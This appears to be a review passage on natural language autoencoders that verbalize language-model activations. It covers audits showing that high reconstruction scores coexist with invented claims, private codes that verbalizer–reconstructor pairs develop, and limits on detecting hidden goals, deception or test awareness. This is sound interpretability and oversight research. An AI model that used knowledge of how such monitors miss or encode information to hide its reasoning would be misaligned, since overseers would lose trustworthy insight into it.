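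To find out what additional training had changed, Blasi Núñez and colleagues fed the verbalizer the difference between the new and original models' activations for the same text. They then trained the verbalizer further, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On models not used in this training, the share of explanations that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. The bonus requires models whose secret is already known, so it loses part of the advantage of training without answers. On a harder task, identifying the kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, the original NLA scored 2.67 out of 5. An older method that needs no training scored 3.55, and an agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

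Bazzani and Mossing changed the verbalizer to read 28 layers at once, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text, but their version still reconstructs only one layer. A separate version learns to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so fewer explanations can cover a long conversation. Averaging helped reveal invented facts that ran over several tokens, but it hid a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of the model's turn.

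They also tried to reduce false claims by having a language model check each explanation against the text and adjust the reward. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA's explanation had included two wrong universities, while the explanation from the NLA trained with the checker referred to a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a short final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness. Claims about the model's inner state earned no reward, because the checker could not verify them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes another way to reduce false claims, which is to train the verbalizer on preferences between outputs.

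Longer training does not reliably make explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 rounds, and scores on all their tests rose sharply during the first 100. After that, the explanations became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem or to indicate when a piece of prose was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information helps little in rebuilding the activation, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with details that help more.

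## Whether a good reconstruction means a true explanation, 2026

An NLA's score applies to the whole explanation, so it doesn't show which claims the reconstructor used. An explanation could contain one true claim that accounts for the whole score and four invented claims that don't lower it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to test claims individually.

### Changing one claim at a time

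Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, starts with a score for the whole explanation z:

- r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction from z, and c₀ is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then replaces a single claim c with a contrary one, leaving the rest alone, and the reconstructor works from the edited explanation z′. The audit measures the drop:

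- Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z′)

If the drop in score exceeds a threshold τ, the claim is grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. For example, if an explanation mentions a greyhound race in Florida and changing "Florida" to "Ohio" does not change the score, the reconstructor did not use the state, so a good score is not evidence that the race was in Florida. A grounded claim can still be false, because a reconstructor can also depend on false claims.

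Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The explanations scored 0.84, yet only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The result depends on careful editing. When one language model did the editing, only 68% of its edits were valid. Most of the invalid ones also changed nearby text, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The final audit used a different editor, whose edits were 99.3% valid, and discarded the invalid ones.

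Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, the score recovered a topic already known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, though claims and topics may behave differently. Repetition could also hide some dependence, since an explanation that mentions rabbits five times may reconstruct the activation just as well after one mention is edited.

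Changing the whole explanation had much larger effects:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Remove function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Remove content words | 0.04 |

The score therefore depends on the general meaning rather than the exact wording, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. The activation may not contain the specific details. After correcting for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the general subject. If the details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write in detail would have to invent many of them. When Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims, the verbalizer learned to arrange its sentences differently, but the share of grounded claims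 did not change.

### Private codes in stories with known facts

Nobody knows exactly what an activation in a real language model contains. Dingeto therefore trained small models from scratch on stories made from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took an activation from between the third and fourth blanks, so it could not contain the activity or the ending. An NLA trained in the standard way then described the activation.

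In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94 even though it described her at a market with a mirror, and later painting and finding a shell.

| Blank | Story | Explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | Forest | Market | 0.10 |
| Object | Compass | Mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | Juggle | Paint | 0.14 |
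| Ending | Bead | Shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and hardly used the only true one. It relied most on "paint". The activation could not contain the activity, so the word must have stood for something else. Private codes like this developed in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories set in a marketplace. The training did not require these codes, just as CycleGAN's training did not require it to hide photographs in its maps.

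To test whether the false words had a meaning that only the trained pair shared, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. For the blanks with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not just worse at reconstruction in general. Another reconstructor, trained on different sentence patterns, gave nearly the same results.

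The experiment shows that codes can develop without any reward for secrecy, but its design probably encouraged them. The warm start trained the verbalizer to fill in all five blanks, including two whose correct answers it couldn't determine. The words in those two blanks carried no true information, so they could be used to encode something else. An NLA that writes free text about a real model can leave out what it can't determine.

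### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to a layer of the target model during training. They try to read chosen facts from the activation, and their errors count towards the model's own loss:

- L = L(language) + w · L(predictors)

The weight w sets how much readability matters compared with predicting text. The correct answers come from the training text, not from an explanation, so the model and predictors have no wording to hide a code in. They could still adapt to each other in other ways, so Dingeto measured readability with new probes trained afterwards.

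On the template stories, the new probes recovered the chosen facts every time. New NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had occurred recently. New probes detected this with an area under the curve of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and the 0.010-nat increase in loss was indistinguishable from zero. The explanations were less reliable than the probes. Of the words that a new verbalizer claimed were in the text, 44% were, compared with 6% without RECAP. But 78% of its claims were grounded at the lowest threshold, so the reconstruction still depended on many false words.

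RECAP also helps only with content that someone has chosen. On the next 64 most common words, the probes did no better with RECAP than without it. Extending it to 512 words raised the loss penalty to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them on every tenth step preserved much of it. Replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so a readable fact need not affect what the model does.

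The hardest limit for oversight may be that training requires correct answers. A program can check whether a text contains the word "forest", but no program exists that can check whether a model suspects it is being tested or intends to deceive.

### Starting from false explanations

An experiment mentioned earlier, in which an NLA reconstructed well from almost entirely implausible statements, tested the effect of a false warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites it as evidence that training for reconstruction does not select for explanations a reader can believe. The experimenters trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and varied only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. They asked Claude for ordinary summaries for one NLA, and for summaries in which every statement was false for another. A different Claude model then judged the claims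 in the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts.

| Summaries in the warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after full training | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Full training therefore made the ordinary NLA less truthful and the other only slightly more truthful, though both ended with nearly the same reconstruction quality. Training did remove useless text. When the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds. A constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false statement that varies with the text can help a great deal.

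A small amount of truth may also have been enough for a good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the text's ending reached an FVE of 0.67.

The low percentages probably don't apply to larger NLAs. The experiment used one small model, 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000, and explanations of at most 150 tokens. For Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were plausible, although its FVE of 0.61 was lower than the small model's. Different judges produced the two sets of figures, but they provide no evidence that a higher FVE means more truthful explanations. A "plausible" claim here fits the text but may not describe what the model was computing.

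### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in what reconstruction measures. Their example is an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, which identifies the activation, and not the second, which states what the activation does.

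If someone replaces the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score will change only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector. A false account of the activation's purpose that leads to the same vector will score as well as the true one. Reconstruction therefore tests whether an explanation is sufficient to recover the activation, but not whether it describes the activation's role accurately.

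Šekrst and Geld contrast this with tests that intervene in the model. In an earlier study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not played the role described in the explanation, the answer would probably not have changed as predicted.

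The strongest evidence that better reconstruction indicates a truer explanation comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from explanations. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness in meaning would produce the same order, because true claims about a text are usually closest to its content, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. They add that if the reconstruction score favoured true claims, training should have made false claims rarer, but their rate stayed roughly level.

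They also question what the steering experiments established. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often, which shows that the activation affects the choice. But the result could be the same whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Similarly, a measure of test awareness may be detecting the artificial style of a prompt rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

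Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that a description of purpose that contributes nothing to reconstruction is a limiting case. Their argument depends only on the weaker premise that a false description can sometimes contribute as much as a true one, and the stories about Mia show that false words can do this. But the deletion tests and Dingeto's audit concern claims about the text, so they don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about the model's reasons, which is what an overseer most wants to know.

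### Choosing between a true account and a false one

Denamganaï tested whether someone who takes an explanation at face value can use it to tell truth from falsehood. Good reconstruction doesn't show that they can, because the relabelling argument applies to NLAs as it does to captions. The proof shows only that good reconstruction and misleading words can occur together, so the two measures might still be correlated in the NLAs that researchers train.

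For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for. It then made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A second language model received the NLA's explanation of one activation from the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account. Because the wording alone can give away the answer, Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from other conversations and calculated

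- gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A is the average share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half. A₀ is the same average computed with the wrong explanations. For Qwen2.5-7B, A was 0.615 and A₀ was 0.563, a gain of 12%. The table shows the gains for two models, first with the original true account and then with a paraphrase of it.

| What the second model read | Original account | Paraphrased account |
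|---|---|---|
| Explanation from Qwen2.5-7B's NLA | 12% | 12.5% |
| Explanation from Gemma-3-12B's NLA | 26% | 25% |
| The conversation itself, for Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The same explanations were much more useful for telling conversations apart. When the false accounts were true descriptions of other conversations, A rose to 0.857 for Qwen. The explanations evidently conveyed the subject but few of the details that separated a true account from a close rival. The results from the conversation itself were near-perfect partly because the study had already used a model reading the conversation to filter out false accounts that the model could not reject.

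Private codes between verbalizer and reconstructor do not seem to explain the weak results. To check for them, Denamganaï compared explanations with accounts in the vector space of either the verbalizer's own reconstructor or the other model's. For Qwen's explanations, the other model's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. For Gemma's, the gain with its own reconstructor was 12 points higher on the original accounts but 18 points lower on the paraphrases. Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some conventions, but both NLAs had trouble with close rivals.

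The reconstruction objective may not be the main cause either. An activation oracle, which is trained on questions with known answers rather than on reconstruction, produced a gain of only 19% for Gemma when asked to describe the text in general. A simple probe trained on Qwen's activations gained 17% with the original accounts and showed no clear gain with the paraphrases. A single activation may not hold enough detail in a form that any of these methods can recover.

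A different test concerned the model's own processing. Denamganaï asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had caused the switch. In matching cases, the hint suggested the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, so only the run without the hint shows whether the hint caused the answer.

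Linear probes on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish these cases, with an area under the curve of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the explanations at that point mentioned a hint, and none of the methods that relied on those explanations gained more than 8%. The explanations therefore omitted information in the activation about why the model had answered as it did. Explanations of other tokens, which the test did not cover, might still mention a hint.

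Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, with symbols marking the suggested answers. Their NLAs' scores rose early in training, but did not rise again with further training or any of their improvements to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The probes in Denamganaï's experiment found some of this information in the activations, so at least part of the failure there was in the explanations.

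### Explanations as leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for leads, then checking those leads by another method, such as steering the model or searching its training data. They never presented reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They also argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. Asking an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian without any such suggestion.

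Their advice to trust themes more than details fits the later experiments. Dingeto found that the reconstruction depended mostly on the general meaning, and Denamganaï found that explanations identified the right conversation. The two sides mostly agree on what NLAs get right, and disagree more about whether to call the results explanations. Šekrst and Geld object to the title of Anthropic's public announcement, which describes the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". They fear that a regulator who reads it will accept an explanation as testimony, or treat the lack of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

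Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also put more trust in claims that recur at nearby tokens, since such claims were more often true. But these repetitions are not independent, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all. A bias the verbalizer learned in the warm start could produce the same false claim at every token.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that explanations carry their plain meaning. They asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. The model read either the text or only NLA explanations of a few of its own activations from that text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording of the question. It read them as ordinary English, so their plain meaning must have contained true information about these broad traits. Claude Opus 4.8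 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader would not have needed the NLA here.

Advice to confirm leads by other means helps most when there is independent evidence to check. Investigators of the unexpected Russian replies, for example, looked for faulty training examples and found them. Šekrst and Geld point out that a real model comes with no record of the right answer about hidden goals or unspoken suspicion. An overseer can then test an explanation only indirectly, by intervening to see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

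### Testing whether a round trip is faithful

A researcher can look for private codes by replacing the regenerator with one trained separately from the forward model. If false claims no longer affect the reconstruction but true ones still do, the original pair probably shared a code. If both affect it less, the new regenerator may be weaker. The replacement needs different training data, because two regenerators trained on the same summaries could make the same mistakes.

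Paraphrasing the intermediate text is a test for codes that depend on exact wording. Removing the content words in a separate run, as Dingeto did, helps confirm that the score can fall at all. But a paraphrase preserves false claims along with true ones. "Mia was at the market" might become "Mia visited the marketplace", and the reconstructor could still treat either sentence as the code for a forest. The released Qwen NLA kept 89% of its score after paraphrasing, even though the audit found that very few of its specific claims mattered.

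Flipping single claims tests the content directly, provided that the researcher can also check each claim against the input:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping it lowers the score | The reconstruction supports the claim | Possible private code, to check with an independent regenerator |
| Flipping it changes nothing | The claim needs other evidence | Probably an invention |

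Each edit must change only one claim, but it must change every mention of that claim in the explanation. Another version of the test takes less compute because it needs no editor. It replaces the claim's words with neutral filler and scores the explanation again. Dingeto found that this version almost always agreed with the full test.

Nobody can fill in the table's columns for claims about a model's reasons by checking the text. Šekrst and Geld suggest extending the flip into an experiment on the model. If editing the claim does not change the reconstruction, the researcher marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the researcher uses the edit to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and observes the result. For example, if an activation represents a decision to soften bad news, changing the explanation to "deliver bad news bluntly" should make the model's replies blunter. The researcher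 should predict behaviour that the edited words do not name, to avoid the objection to the "mouse" edit.
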